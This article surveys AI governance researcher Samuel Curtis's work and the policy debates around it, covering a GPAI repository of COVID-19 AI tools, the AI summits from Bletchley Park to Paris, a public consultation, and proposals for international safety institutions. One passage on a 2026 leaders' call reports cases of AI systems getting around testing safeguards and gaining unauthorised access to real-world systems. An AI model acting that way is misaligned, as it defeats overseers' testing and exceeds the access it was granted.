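# Samuel Curtis on AI summits and international AI governance institutions

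## Samuel Curtis's career and published work

Samuel Curtis is a researcher in AI governance, which covers the laws, standards, institutions and voluntary commitments that shape how people build and use artificial intelligence. He worked for several years at The Future Society, a nonprofit based in the United States and Europe, and now works at the US government's centre for testing advanced AI models. The Future Society has advised on the intergovernmental AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023, the government institutes that test AI models, and the European Union's AI Act. It is hard to tell how much of that advice was Curtis's own, because his name is confirmed on only a handful of texts, most of which are about other subjects.

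According to his contributor biography at the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), Curtis has a bachelor's degree in biochemistry, biophysics and molecular biology from Whitman College and a master's in global affairs from Tsinghua University, through the Schwarzman Scholars programme. The biography lists him as an Associate in AI Governance at The Future Society.

Curtis probably moved into government some time after April 2024, when a draft still gave his affiliation as The Future Society, but the date is uncertain. SSRN, a repository for academic papers, lists him at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), on its page for the *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* by Curtis, Iyer and colleagues (2025). The paper went online on 7 March 2025, but the centre was called the US AI Safety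 Institute until June 2025, so the affiliation must have been updated after the paper was posted. The posting date therefore doesn't establish when he moved, and he may have joined the centre under its older name.

The centre, part of NIST, has since changed its name again, to the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Hendrix (2026), in *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, describes the White House campaign behind the new vocabulary. According to NIST, the centre's tasks include evaluating models for cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons risks, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments. The second task fits poorly with The Future Society's wish to spread safety rules across borders, but there is no evidence that Curtis changed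 his mind when he changed employers. The mandate is the agency's, and no confirmed text by Curtis defends it.

The Future Society began in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School, according to InfluenceWatch, a website that profiles advocacy groups. It organises a yearly conference, the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law. Its earlier work was varied. It helped develop Rwanda's national AI policy and ran a project on using AI against modern slavery. Its newer work is mostly about powerful AI systems. The Future Society's *International AI Governance* lists the organisation's current aims, which include shared reporting and early warning for AI incidents, and helping governments, mainly middle powers, adopt rules for powerful AI systems.

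That newer work often refers to "frontier AI," the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so which models count changes as the technology improves. It also uses the EU AI Act's term "general-purpose AI model" for a model that can perform many different tasks and that companies can build into many products. Such a model can be much less capable than frontier models.

### The texts that name him

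Five texts name Curtis as an author or as a member of the project team. Four come from one project for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), a voluntary international body that brings together experts from government, industry, academia and civil society. (Writers on EU law use the same four letters for "general-purpose AI".)

- GPAI's *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response* (2020) has Curtis as lead analyst in a team of eight from The Future Society, with Sacha Alanoca as project manager and Nicolas Miailhe as research director.
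- Curtis, Bora and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, invited developers to describe AI systems they had built or adapted for the pandemic. This was a post on OECD.AI, the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development. The other authors were Rui Wang and Miailhe.
- Curtis, Bora and colleagues, in *AI-Powered Immediate Response to Pandemics*, an interim report from late 2021, summarised the most promising systems. Curtis was project manager.
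- Curtis and Miailhe (2022), in *Three takeaways from classifying AI systems designed to fight the COVID-19 pandemic*, drew general lessons from the work, again on OECD.AI.
- The research agenda on AI safety and society, dated January 2025, has fourteen authors. Curtis comes first, but the order is almost exactly alphabetical and the contact author is Colleen McKenzie of the AI Objectives Institute, so his position is no evidence that he led it.

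The two OECD.AI posts are a better guide to Curtis's opinions than the two GPAI reports, since both posts carry a notice that the views are solely the authors'. Teams produced the reports on commission, and a job title in the credits does not show who wrote which passage.

Curtis's name also comes up in connection with better-known publications: the blueprint for the European AI Office (2023), the report on a network of AI safety institutes (2024) and the report on the public consultation before the Paris summit (2024). Only The Future Society is confirmed as their author, and Curtis may or may not have contributed to them.

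### The COVID-19 repository

The pandemic project is Curtis's earliest work on record and the one where his role is clearest. GPAI formed a subgroup of experts on pandemics in August 2020, and in October The Future Society began cataloguing AI projects for it, with a report due in early December. The analysts surveyed the subgroup's members for two weeks and did desk research. By 23 November they had 93 entries from 20 countries and regions. GPAI classified 65 as tools and applications, 19 as platforms for speeding up research, eight as ethical or policy frameworks and one as a governance mechanism.

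Two pairs of reviewers, made up of AI policy researchers and medical experts, then scored the 84 tools and platforms from 1 to 5, once for relevance to this and future pandemics and once for availability, adoption and feasibility combined. The 30 highest scorers went onto a shortlist, and the analysts added six more high scorers to cover kinds of work missing from the top 30. They had also planned to assess compliance with data rules and the OECD's AI principles, but dropped this because the projects were too new or had published too little.

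The results depended a good deal on who did the searching. The United States, China, New Zealand and India had the largest shares of the catalogue, and two members of the subgroup worked at New Zealand universities. The analysts acknowledged that their list was skewed towards projects that were already visible, that the team or the subgroup knew about, or that had material in languages they could read. They also wrote that China had very few entries, which is hard to reconcile with its place among the four largest unless they meant few relative to the work going on there.

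In 2021 the subgroup commissioned an upgrade to create a "living repository", an open dataset kept up to date, and to find one to three systems that GPAI could support. *Survey* went online on 26 July with a deadline of 2 August. The questionnaire took an estimated 15 to 25 minutes and was open to anyone involved in developing an AI system used against COVID-19, including repurposed older systems. Other organisations passed on the invitation, including the World Privacy Forum in *AI systems developed in response to COVID-19*. Meanwhile the analysts began classifying systems from the 2020 catalogue. Curtis and colleagues ended up with 66 systems from desk research and survey responses. They gave no separate figure for the survey, so it is unclear how much of the repository rests on developers' own answers.

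For the categories they used a draft framework from the OECD, which was then out for public consultation. It divided the description of an AI system into four dimensions:

- context, including who the users are and how much choice they have;
- data and input, including how the data were collected and whether they are structured;
- the AI model, including how its developers built or trained it;
- task and output, including how autonomously the system acts.

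This identifies the kind of system but not whether it is worth supporting, which GPAI needed to know. So the team and GPAI's committee added more practical headings: the system's purpose, origin, type of method, intended users and beneficiaries, and details of its dataset. Curtis and Miailhe later described this second framework as also covering how systems performed and what barriers, technical or otherwise, they had met.

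COVI, a contact-tracing app, is an example of a classified system. The information in its written summary, arranged under the added headings, is roughly as follows.

| Heading | COVI |
| --- | --- |
| Purpose | A phone app that gives each user a daily COVID-19 risk score, with advice based on public health guidelines |
| Origin | Researchers led by Mila, an AI institute in Canada, starting in May 2020 |
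| Method | A Transformer (a type of neural network) to predict how contagious a person is, plus a simulator of how the virus spreads |
| Users | Members of the public; health officials could use the resulting models |
| Data | With consent: age, sex, health conditions, symptoms, behaviour, rough location, and random IDs logged when two phones with the app come within two metres |

According to the summary, Mila had finished the design and hoped for the Canadian government's endorsement in early June 2020. The government chose a different app that collected less personal data, citing the privacy concerns of provincial and territorial leaders. Curtis and colleagues still judged that COVI had a high potential to scale to other countries because its code was open, its data use consensual and its privacy protections strong, although those protections had not persuaded the only government that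 had considered them. Their judgement rests on the app's design, and the entry contains no results from actual use.

This matters because GPAI's committee selected systems for their potential to scale and their potential to mitigate this and future pandemics. It used the classifications to cut the 66 systems to 26, and then to a first group of 11 candidates for partnership. Some of the 11 had solid documentation. The documentation for the C-19 Index, which predicts who is at risk of severe complications, included a test on data that covered 14,000 COVID-19 cases in New York City. The simplest version of the model scored 0.731 and the two fuller versions scored 0.810 on a standard measure of how well a model separates two groups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

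GeoSpark Analytics, a private company, built a dashboard that searched news and social media for signs of outbreaks. The company said its technology had flagged a disease outbreak in Wuhan on 31 December 2019, eight days before the World Health Organization voiced concern. The analysts could find no public details of the data or the models and had to rely on the company's blog posts. By October 2021, the dashboard was no longer open to the public. The analysts also wrote that it was difficult to assess how well the Johns Hopkins US Risk Model, a county-level forecasting tool, would scale, and that it was unclear whether anyone used it. Both systems made the final 11, so a place on that list seems to have meant that a system sounded useful and deserved a closer look.

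GPAI's *AI and Pandemic Response Working Group* (2021) set out a plan for 2022 to interview the teams behind promising systems about what they needed, such as money, data, legal help or public acceptance, before choosing one to three systems.

The bigger gap is that the repository could not show whether AI had helped against COVID-19. It recorded what systems were for and, where possible, what their developers had reported, but did not independently measure their effects. Better access to developers might not have changed this much. The Living Library's *Artificial Intelligence in the COVID-19 Response* summarises a separate review of AI in clinical care, which also counted 66 applications, though from a different list. That review, a systematic search of academic and other literature, still found limited evidence on most AI products in use.

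The project also tested the OECD framework. Curtis and Miailhe found the framework reliable overall and sent the OECD a few suggestions, which they did not publish. They gave no figures on whether two people classifying the same system would agree, which is the check one would most want for such a tool.

They could report with more confidence on what information was missing. Academic groups described the technical side of their systems in detail but rarely discussed deployment. Companies described deployment in detail but rarely discussed the technical side, and they sometimes exaggerated or made false claims. The 2021 post had made much the same point about both groups before the survey collected any answers. The entries support it fairly well, and GeoSpark is the clearest case.

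From this, Curtis and Miailhe argued that the situation was unlikely to improve substantially unless engineers had incentives to report what they build and where it is used. They called for a mix of binding law, softer instruments such as standards, and self-regulation, and gave the documentation and monitoring duties in the proposed EU AI Act as an example. Their argument about incentives seems right for public information. They also claimed that developers' secrecy leaves regulators largely unaware of the systems that exist. The repository is weaker evidence for that claim, since it reflects what outside analysts could find with a web search and a one-week survey. Regulators can sometimes compel disclosure, and the repository doesn't show how much they would learn by doing so.

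## The AI summits from Bletchley Park to Paris

Curtis and Miailhe wanted a mix of binding law, standards and self-regulation. The AI summit series, which moved from Bletchley Park in November 2023 to Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, has relied mostly on voluntary promises. No confirmed text or speech by Curtis deals with any of the summits. The Future Society's position comes from his colleagues. In *10 AI Governance Priorities*, Jeanmaire, Galissaire and colleagues (2025) credited the Paris summit with some useful initiatives but warned that major risks would probably go unchecked without enforceable rules. Three of the four authors worked at The Future Society and the fourth at Renaissance Numérique, a French think tank.

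A summit cannot pass laws, but it sets a deadline for leaders and company executives, who want something to announce when they arrive. The host government chooses the topics and the guests. In *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, a policy memo written mostly before the Paris summit, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) argued that the first two summits succeeded because they were held regularly, drew in heads of state and covered the most advanced AI systems, which no other forum was dedicated to. They also thought the summits had given safety teams inside AI companies more influence.

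This is a friendly assessment by people close to the process. Organisers of earlier summits took part in the workshop behind the memo, and two of its thirty authors worked at Google DeepMind. Miailhe, by then at the company PRISM Eval, was also an author.

### Bletchley Park and Seoul

The British government kept the first summit narrow. According to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, Bletchley concentrated on advanced capabilities and extreme risks because the United Nations, the OECD and others were already working on wider social questions. The attending countries agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, which the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes as recognising both a shared view of AI's opportunities and risks and the need to work together on frontier AI safety. They also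 set up the panel that later wrote the International AI Safety Report.

A smaller group backed a separate statement on testing models for safety. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The countries include the United States but not China, which had agreed to the declaration.

The Seoul meeting in May 2024 was a "mini summit", partly online, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. Its main product was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, in which companies promised to publish frameworks for handling severe risks from their models. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute counts 20 signatories. Velasco and colleagues point out that the companies were due to present their frameworks in Paris. This is probably the best example of how the series is supposed to work, with promises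 made at one summit due at the next.

The commitments are voluntary, so they impose no penalty on a company that publishes a weak framework or ignores a strong one. In April 2025, Jeanmaire and colleagues were still urging governments to create a way to check whether companies had kept their earlier promises. In September 2026, a group of national leaders called on companies to develop "transparent safety protocols", which is close to what the Seoul signatories had agreed to do two years earlier. Both texts suggest that publication alone had not satisfied governments or civil society, though neither records which companies published what.

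The commitments did serve as a template. Velasco and colleagues write that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI built on them, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute sees them reflected in similar commitments by Chinese companies. This influence may matter more than the original promises, since others can add stronger checks to the same ideas.

The ministers' statement from Seoul also mentioned intellectual property, environmental impact and small businesses' access to AI resources. The law firm Freshfields expected later summits to discuss such issues in more depth, and the French organisers did broaden the agenda.

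### The Paris consultation

France's summit, held on 10 and 11 February 2025, had five work streams. Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* lists them as global governance, trust in AI, AI for public services, innovation and culture, and the future of work. To collect ideas beforehand, five organisations ran an open consultation in partnership with the French presidency. They were The Future Society, the AI & Society Institute at ENS-PSL, the French Digital Council (CNNum), the online consultation platform Make.org, and a technology policy hub at Sciences Po. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini supported the consultation.

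Nicolas Moës, The Future Society's executive director, spoke for the organisation in Make.org's announcement, *Launch of an Open Consultation to Engage Citizens, Academics, and Civil Society*. Caroline Jeanmaire presented the consultation's results at a side event in Paris, according to Renaissance Numérique (2025). There is no evidence that Curtis took part, and he may already have left the organisation.

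The consultation had separate strands for citizens and experts. Citizens answered a single question on Make.org's platform: "What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?" The question is also the title of the final report (2024). Citizens could post proposals, vote on other people's (for, against or neutral), and add labels such as "realistic" or "nonsense". Between mid-September and 4 November 2024, 11,661 people took part and cast 121,325 votes. They submitted 575 proposals, of which the organisers validated 502. (The online results page lists 649 proposals, with the same number of participants and votes.) Participants cast about ten votes each on average, and at most around one in twenty made a proposal.

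The analysts then sorted the proposals by their votes:

- More than 60% in favour put a proposal in the "consensus zone".
- Less than 60% in favour and more than 15% against put it in the "controversy zone".
- The analysts set aside proposals with more than 60% against or more than 40% neutral.

To remove borderline cases, they kept only consensus proposals with over 63% in favour, and controversial ones with under 55% in favour and over 20% against. They grouped the remaining proposals by meaning into 15 popular ideas and nine controversial ones.

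That buffer is thin because each validated proposal received about 240 votes on average, so chance alone can move the result by about six percentage points either way. This matters little for the most popular idea, which combined 34 proposals, but more for ideas that rested on five or six.

The ideas with the most support were quite general. According to the results page for *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, 86% agreed with monitoring the expansion of AI and better defining its role in society, 85% with harmonising ethics and global governance, and 81% with stronger legal frameworks. More specific proposals divided people. The largest group, 56 proposals for using AI to ease administrative procedures, was among the controversial ideas, and one of these proposals had 43% support and 43% opposition. A proposal to ban AI had more support (44%) than opposition (38%).

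The Future Society led the expert strand, in which academics, research institutes and civil society organisations sent written contributions on the summit's themes. It counts over 200 contributors from academia, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents. Jeanmaire and colleagues call them experts in one place and expert organisations in another, so it is unclear whether the 200 are people or institutions. The experts did not vote, so the weight of each recommendation depended more on the judgement of whoever read the contributions than it would have with a vote.

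The Future Society combined both strands into five priorities: global governance, shared safety standards, education, environmental sustainability, and AI in the public interest. The combination loses some information. On education, for example, citizens favored training people in AI's biases and ethical use, but they were split on bringing AI into school curricula, both as a subject and as a teaching tool. The most concrete safety proposals, a report card on companies' commitments and clear thresholds for oversight, are not among the citizens' 24 ideas, so they presumably came from the experts.

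The bigger limitation is that participants selected themselves. People aged 55 or over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 35 to 44 cast 8% and make up 15%. These population figures are for France, although the organisers presented the consultation as global and ran it in English and French. The published breakdown covers age, gender and status but not country. Reweighting the votes by age would help only a little, because people who choose to spend time on AI policy probably have different opinions from people of the same age who don't. I am therefore wary of reading the 86% as a measure of public opinion, though the consultation may still have been a good way to collect ideas.

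Democracy Without Borders describes a coalition's plan for 2025 and 2026 to recruit 10,000 people from over 100 countries, matched to each country's population by age, gender and education, and have them learn about the subject before giving their views. This method would be slower and more expensive, but its percentages would be more informative.

### What Paris delivered

The organisers were due to receive a summary of the contributions in December 2024, about two months before the summit. The table lists the five priorities alongside related outcomes. The sources for the initiatives in the last column are Jeanmaire and colleagues, techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* and the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that develops guidelines on responsible AI.

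| Priority | Proposals from the consultation | Related outcome in Paris |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Global governance | International scientific cooperation on AI risks; a real role for civil society and the Global South | Publication of the International AI Safety Report |
| Shared safety standards | A report card on companies' commitments; clear thresholds for oversight | None among the initiatives in these three accounts |
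| Education and work | A global education initiative; a task force on disruption to jobs | Observatories on AI and the workforce; a pledge by companies on AI at work |
| Environment | A "GreenAI Leaderboard"; mandatory efficiency standards | The AI Energy Score Leaderboard |
| Public interest | AI for healthcare, climate action and combating disinformation | The CurrentAI foundation |

On this comparison, Paris did best on proposals for new projects or sources of information, and worst on those that would have constrained companies. In the environmental row, which is typical, the summit produced a leaderboard but no mandatory standards. The matches are weak evidence that the consultation influenced anyone, because governments had commissioned the safety report at Bletchley, long before the consultation opened, and some of the other projects may also have been under way by then.

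Renaissance Numérique (2025) valued the consultation but complained that civil society is typically heard only after decisions have been made. Komaitis (2025), in *At the AI Action Summit, bragging rights for hosts*, similarly wanted a different process for involving stakeholders, with results that those stakeholders fully supported. The consultation closed three months before the summit, so it avoided the timing problem, at least formally, but it gave participants no say over what the organisers did with the results.

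Davies (2025), in *'Devoid of any meaning'*, reported that experts called the AI Action Summit a "missed opportunity". According to CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit*, many civil society groups that had been enthusiastic after Bletchley were extremely disappointed by the final declaration and the focus on the AI race. The United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the declaration, titled *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025).

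But the critics wanted different things from the summit, and it would have been difficult to satisfy them all in two days. The groups that CSIS describes wanted more attention to the dangers of frontier models. In *AI Action Summit in Paris*, AlgorithmWatch regretted a missed chance to promote alternatives to massive general-purpose models controlled by a few companies.

The Partnership on AI was more positive. It welcomed the pledge on AI at work, which covers training, workers' privacy and the people who label and clean data for AI systems. The Partnership had an interest in the pledge, which its own guidelines had informed. Computer Weekly also found agreement that the summit had opened more room for competing visions of AI. I think that the summit did broaden the discussion, but that the critics are right about frontier safety. The Seoul summit had set a deadline for AI developers to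 show their frameworks, and none of the outcomes in the table set another.

The Future Society and Renaissance Numérique followed up by asking civil society organisations what should come next. At their side event on 11 February, 61 participants suggested ways to fill gaps in governance. The organisers condensed the suggestions into 15 priorities and then ten, and 44 organisations ranked these later in the month. A first place earned ten points, a second place nine, and so on. The top three were:

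- legally binding "red lines" against certain high-risk or uncontrollable systems (7.25 on average);
- independent audits, with verification of safety commitments and penalties for breaking them (6.52);
- crisis management and rapid response (5.98).

Regular high-level AI summits came last, with 3.16.

Jeanmaire and colleagues call these averages consensus scores, which is a bit misleading because an average of 7.25 could mean that nearly everyone ranked an item third or fourth, or that many ranked it first and many others near the bottom. The averages would add up to 55 if every organisation had ranked all ten items, but they add up to about 49, so some organisations must have left items out. Jeanmaire and colleagues acknowledge the small sample and present the ranking as a starting point. Still, the preference for enforcement over more summits is clear enough, and it comes from groups that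 had mostly been invited into the process through events like this one.

### New Delhi and the two calls of 2026

Velasco and colleagues had warned that a broad agenda like the French one could draw the series into wider disputes about technology and make cooperation harder. They proposed two tracks. One would bring together the leading AI countries and companies to discuss governing advanced AI. The other would cover public benefits, with the host choosing the topics and more countries able to join. A small permanent team would carry knowledge from one summit to the next. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, and interim meetings would track progress on past promises. These changes seem a sensible answer to the weakness that Seoul exposed, where the follow-up to one host's agreement depended on the next host's interests, although the promises would still be voluntary.

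The fourth summit, the India AI Impact Summit, took place in New Delhi in February 2026. Jeanmaire and colleagues had wanted it to set up working groups on red lines and risk thresholds, checks on earlier commitments, and crisis protocols. A side event covered safety coordination, and its speakers included the head of the OECD and ministers from Singapore and Malaysia, according to Digital Watch's *Policymaker’s Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. The Future Society held an expert workshop elsewhere the same month and concluded afterwards that enforceable red lines still required agreed thresholds, a means of verification and a diplomatic coalition.

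The next push came from outside the summit series, when leaders published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) on 21 September 2026, just before the UN General Assembly. It refers to recent cases of AI systems getting around testing safeguards and gaining unauthorised access to real-world systems. The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore a new international institution that could convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

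The first list of signatories has twenty countries and the European Commission, but none of the four countries that had hosted the main summits. The Hague Insider's *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia* (2026) stressed the absence of the United States and China, which left it doubtful whether global rules would follow. By 6 November, The Future Society counted thirty countries and the European Union as supporters. It advised them to start by agreeing on verifiable rules and building the means to check them.

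Three days later, President Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). The text lists the Seoul commitments and the Call for Control among the work it builds on, and promises a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but did not agree on shared limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said the declaration was weak.

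These promises are more specific than the ones at Bletchley, but fewer of the important countries and companies made them. Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call. Only two of the six countries, Canada and France, were among the ten behind the Bletchley statement on testing. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed both texts. Google and Meta, two of the largest AI developers, had joined the Bletchley statement and the Seoul commitments but did not sign the Paris Call.

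## International institutions and the EU AI Act

The Paris Call's promise of a common framework for evaluating frontier models leaves open who should evaluate them and with what authority. Hedin and Curtis (2023) addressed part of this question in *Strengthening the AI Operating Environment*, arguing that the public needs independent evidence of how well AI systems work and that the people who use these systems need the skills to test them. This paper is in addition to the five texts listed earlier.

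The Future Society's better-known work in this area is credited to people other than Samuel Curtis. Nicolas Moës, Yolanda Lannquist, Niki Iliadis and Nicolas Miailhe signed its principles for global institutions, and the organisation credits Moës and Frank Ryan with its proposal for tiers in the EU AI Act. OECD.AI's author page for George Gor lists a post about the organisation's report on AI safety institutes, but its page for Curtis does not. Curtis's profile at FAS lists no articles, so it doesn't show what he wrote there.

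### Curtis's case for testing from the bottom up

Hedin, a consultant, and Curtis wrote their paper for a workshop on AI in legal work, held in Portugal in June 2023. They thought early AI governance had produced plenty of ethical principles but few ways to put them into practice. Later efforts turned the principles into standards and laws, which mostly constrain AI applications and the companies that make them. Hedin and Curtis called this approach "top-down" and considered it necessary, at least in its less heavy-handed forms, but insufficient. They wanted to add a "bottom-up" approach that makes an AI system's surroundings, including its users, more resistant to misuse.

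Their first proposal was a permanent programme of public benchmarks. Plenty of evaluations already existed, but they tended to measure one narrow capability under tidy conditions, and many ran only once. Companies' white papers were worse, since their purpose was to sell a product. The new benchmarks would:

- copy real working conditions, and test the whole system of people and technology around a model;
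- produce results that non-experts can understand and that regulators in any country can use;
- run on a regular schedule, with a public authority as sponsor and with data and procedures open to inspection;
- be cheap enough, and carry little enough risk to a company's reputation, that many developers take part.

This would have filled the biggest gap in the COVID-19 repository, which had to rely mostly on what developers chose to report. But the last two requirements conflict. If the results are public and easy to understand, a developer with a weak product has good reason not to take part, and the paper proposes no way to make it do so. A law could require participation, but the bottom-up programme would then depend on top-down authority.

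The second proposal was a library of guides for "local validation," which tests whether a particular system works on the particular job it was given. Hedin and Curtis illustrated the difference with American lawsuits, in which each side must hand over documents relevant to the case. From 2006 to 2011, NIST sponsored a series of studies of software that searches for such documents. The studies showed that the software could do the job reasonably well, which gave lawyers a basis for using it and courts a basis for allowing it. But they did not show that it would work in every case, so courts and opposing parties still expect a check on the results each time.

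Suppose the software picks out 10,000 of 100,000 documents, and lawyers confirm that 8,000 of these are relevant. To check what it missed, they read a random sample of 1,000 from the 90,000 rejected documents and find 20 relevant ones. This suggests that the software missed about 1,800 relevant documents and found about 82% of the total. Because the sample is small, the true percentage could plausibly be anywhere from about 75% to 89%. Many lawyers would need help deciding whether that is good enough and, if it isn't, how many more documents to read.

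In mid-2023, the library was still only a goal, but a project under The Future Society and the engineering association IEEE had drafted a first instalment, consisting of a model protocol for document searches, a line-by-line commentary and a handbook on sampling. The benchmark programme was at an earlier stage. A working group that included agencies from both sides of the Atlantic had agreed that the programme was needed and had agreed on an outline, but had no timetable.

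Document searches are a favourable example for the bottom-up approach because an opponent wants to find mistakes and a judge can order another search. A defendant whom a court's software rates as likely to reoffend may have neither the data nor the money to challenge the score. Hedin and Curtis conceded in a footnote that informing the public does not necessarily empower it, and that people also need legal and practical means to act. The approach helps even less against someone who uses a model to build a weapon, because the victims never get to evaluate the system.

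Even so, the paper concluded that bottom-up measures should often be "the solution of first recourse", because they have milder side effects on innovation. This goes further than its opening claim that the two approaches complement each other. The authors' view of the technology helps explain this preference. They wrote that people sometimes overstated the risks, and that large language models were "still simply statistical models of discourse tokens," well short of general intelligence. They took the risks of narrower systems seriously, including threats to privacy, fairness and the rule of law. Curtis was willing to sign this passage in 2023, but AI has advanced a great deal since then, so it is poor evidence of what he thinks now.

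### Ten principles for global institutions

Curtis's colleagues started from a more alarming picture. Their essay appeared in WFEO-CEIT's *Safety and Global Governance of Generative AI* (2024), a collection of 29 essays from a committee of the World Federation of Engineering Organizations and a science association in Shenzhen. The editors stress that each essay gives only its authors' views. Moës and his co-authors proposed ten principles, which in shortened form are:

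1. Assume that the risks of these models are broad, unpredictable and possibly existential, whatever the use.
2. Build in safety, security and ethics from the start.
3. Add independent evaluations to companies' own, and let regulators halt or change a model's development.
4. Apply the same baseline scrutiny to every technology and distribution channel, including open-source release.
5. Place the main liability on powerful companies, with specific duties for roles such as safety officer.
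6. Make safety part of a company's culture, not an add-on.
7. Require developers to prove with evidence that their safety practices work.
8. Build up expertise in the public sector, independently of industry.
9. Keep rules adaptable without letting industry dilute them, and give civil society a role in oversight.
10. Coordinate rules across countries so that they become stricter together and companies can't shop for the most lenient one.

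About half of the essay's "institutional design principles" describe how companies should behave, and the first is a claim about risk. The third, eighth, ninth and tenth deal most with institutions. None of them specifies what kind of body should do the work, who should pay for it or what happens when a government refuses to cooperate.

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) started from what needs doing internationally and sketched four bodies to do it. A Commission on Frontier AI would build scientific consensus on opportunities and risks, much as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for the climate. An Advanced AI Governance Organisation would set standards, help countries adopt them and perhaps monitor compliance. A Frontier AI Collaborative would widen access to the technology, and an AI Safety Project would give leading researchers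 the computing power and model access to work on safety together.

The two proposals fit together fairly well, because the principles could serve as a checklist for the four bodies. But a Collaborative that spreads powerful models to more countries could conflict with the first principle, which treats such models as dangerous in any use. Ho and colleagues were themselves unsure whether such a body could spread the benefits without also spreading dangerous capabilities.

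### The network of AI safety institutes

The closest existing body to any of this is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a network of government institutes that includes the American centre where Curtis now works. According to its mission statement (2024), institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission launched it in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. The countries were Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

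The Future Society published its report *Weaving a Safety Net* shortly before the launch and summarised it in *Safer together* (2024). The organisation hoped members would share test methods, exchange staff and respond jointly to incidents. They might also recognise each other's evaluations, so that a developer would not have to repeat the same test in ten places.

Judged against the ten principles, the network does best on independent evaluation and public expertise, and much worse on the power to stop a dangerous model. Its members describe themselves as technical organisations, and several depend on agreements with companies for access to models. *The AI Safety Institute Network*, a comparison of members by the Centre for Future Generations, gives regulation as the first function of the EU's AI Office, and research, standards and international coordination as the functions of the American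 institute. If an institute without legal powers finds a serious problem, it can warn its government or the developer, but it can't force either to act.

Mutual recognition saves money, but it also gives a developer a reason to choose the most lenient tester, which is the risk described in the tenth principle. The network would need minimum standards for a test before members agreed to trust each other's results.

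*Safer together* sets out three ways to run a secretariat, the small staff that would coordinate the work:

| Secretariat | Main advantage | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rotates between members | Members share influence and work | Priorities drift and experience gets lost at each handover |
| Stays in one country | Stable, with local expertise to draw on | The host dominates, or others think it does |
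| Sits inside a body such as the UN or OECD | Legitimacy, and links to countries without institutes | Slow decisions, less focus on frontier risks, and harder cooperation with companies |

The Future Society's summary doesn't choose between these options. The summit series' agenda changed with each host, which is a reason to be wary of rotation. A permanent base in one country has also become harder to recommend, because the American institute's name and mandate have changed so much since 2024. *Safer together* had warned that political shifts could make institutes stop cooperating, so relying too much on a partner for critical safety work could be risky. That leaves the UN or the OECD as the more durable choice, though a slower one. The Future Society was cautious about the UN, and advised the network to work with it selectively to protect the network's independence and technical focus.

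One reasonable objection to putting much effort into international bodies is that they take years to build, while governments already have courts, inspectors and the power to fine, and companies directly control their models. Before the network's launch, CSIS warned in *The AI Safety Institute International Network* that collaboration had drawbacks as well as benefits. The drawbacks are greatest for small institutes. The Centre for Future Generations put the American institute's funding at $10 million for 2024/25, so every joint exercise competed with domestic testing for resources. Hedin and Curtis similarly preferred to put skills where people use AI, though they also wanted benchmarks that would work across borders.

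The counterargument is that national measures alone cannot contain the risks. Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez, in another essay in the WFEO-CEIT collection, pointed out that more than 190 jurisdictions face the same risks, and that fixing a problem in one does not stop it from spreading to others. Robert Trager and Fynn Heide, in the same collection, accepted that domestic enforcement is usually faster and proposed to build on it. Their international organisation would audit governments rather than companies, as the International Civil Aviation Organization does for air safety. Countries could then refuse to import goods whose supply chains included AI from jurisdictions that seriously violated the standards.

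This answers the objection better than a general appeal to cooperation does, because it leaves inspections and fines to national authorities. The trade threat is the weak part. It could work well against a small country that wants to become a haven for unregulated developers, but it would be far less credible against the United States or China, which most other countries can't afford to cut off.

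### Tiers for general-purpose AI

The EU is where The Future Society's ideas can be compared with an actual law. The AI Act began as a law about uses. The European Commission's 2021 draft put the heaviest duties on systems for sensitive tasks, such as screening job applicants, which left it unclear what to do about a model that can perform almost any task. The Future Society's *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023) proposed three tiers:

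- generative AI systems, the products that companies build on top of models, with more than 400 providers;
- "Type-I" general-purpose models, with about 14 providers;
- "Type-II" models, the most advanced, with about ten providers.

Type-II models would have had to meet the full list of requirements, Type-I models only some of them, and generative AI systems fewer still. Six companies appeared in both groups of model providers, so the rules for models would have covered about 18 companies. This was a selling point because hundreds of smaller firms would have had only light duties.

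The proposal sorted models into tiers by how general their capabilities are, which The Future Society said predicts risk "quite well." Because generality is hard to measure, the proposal used the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in until a better measure was available. Developers know this number early because computing power is a major part of their costs, so a regulator can find out which models need attention before anyone has tested them.

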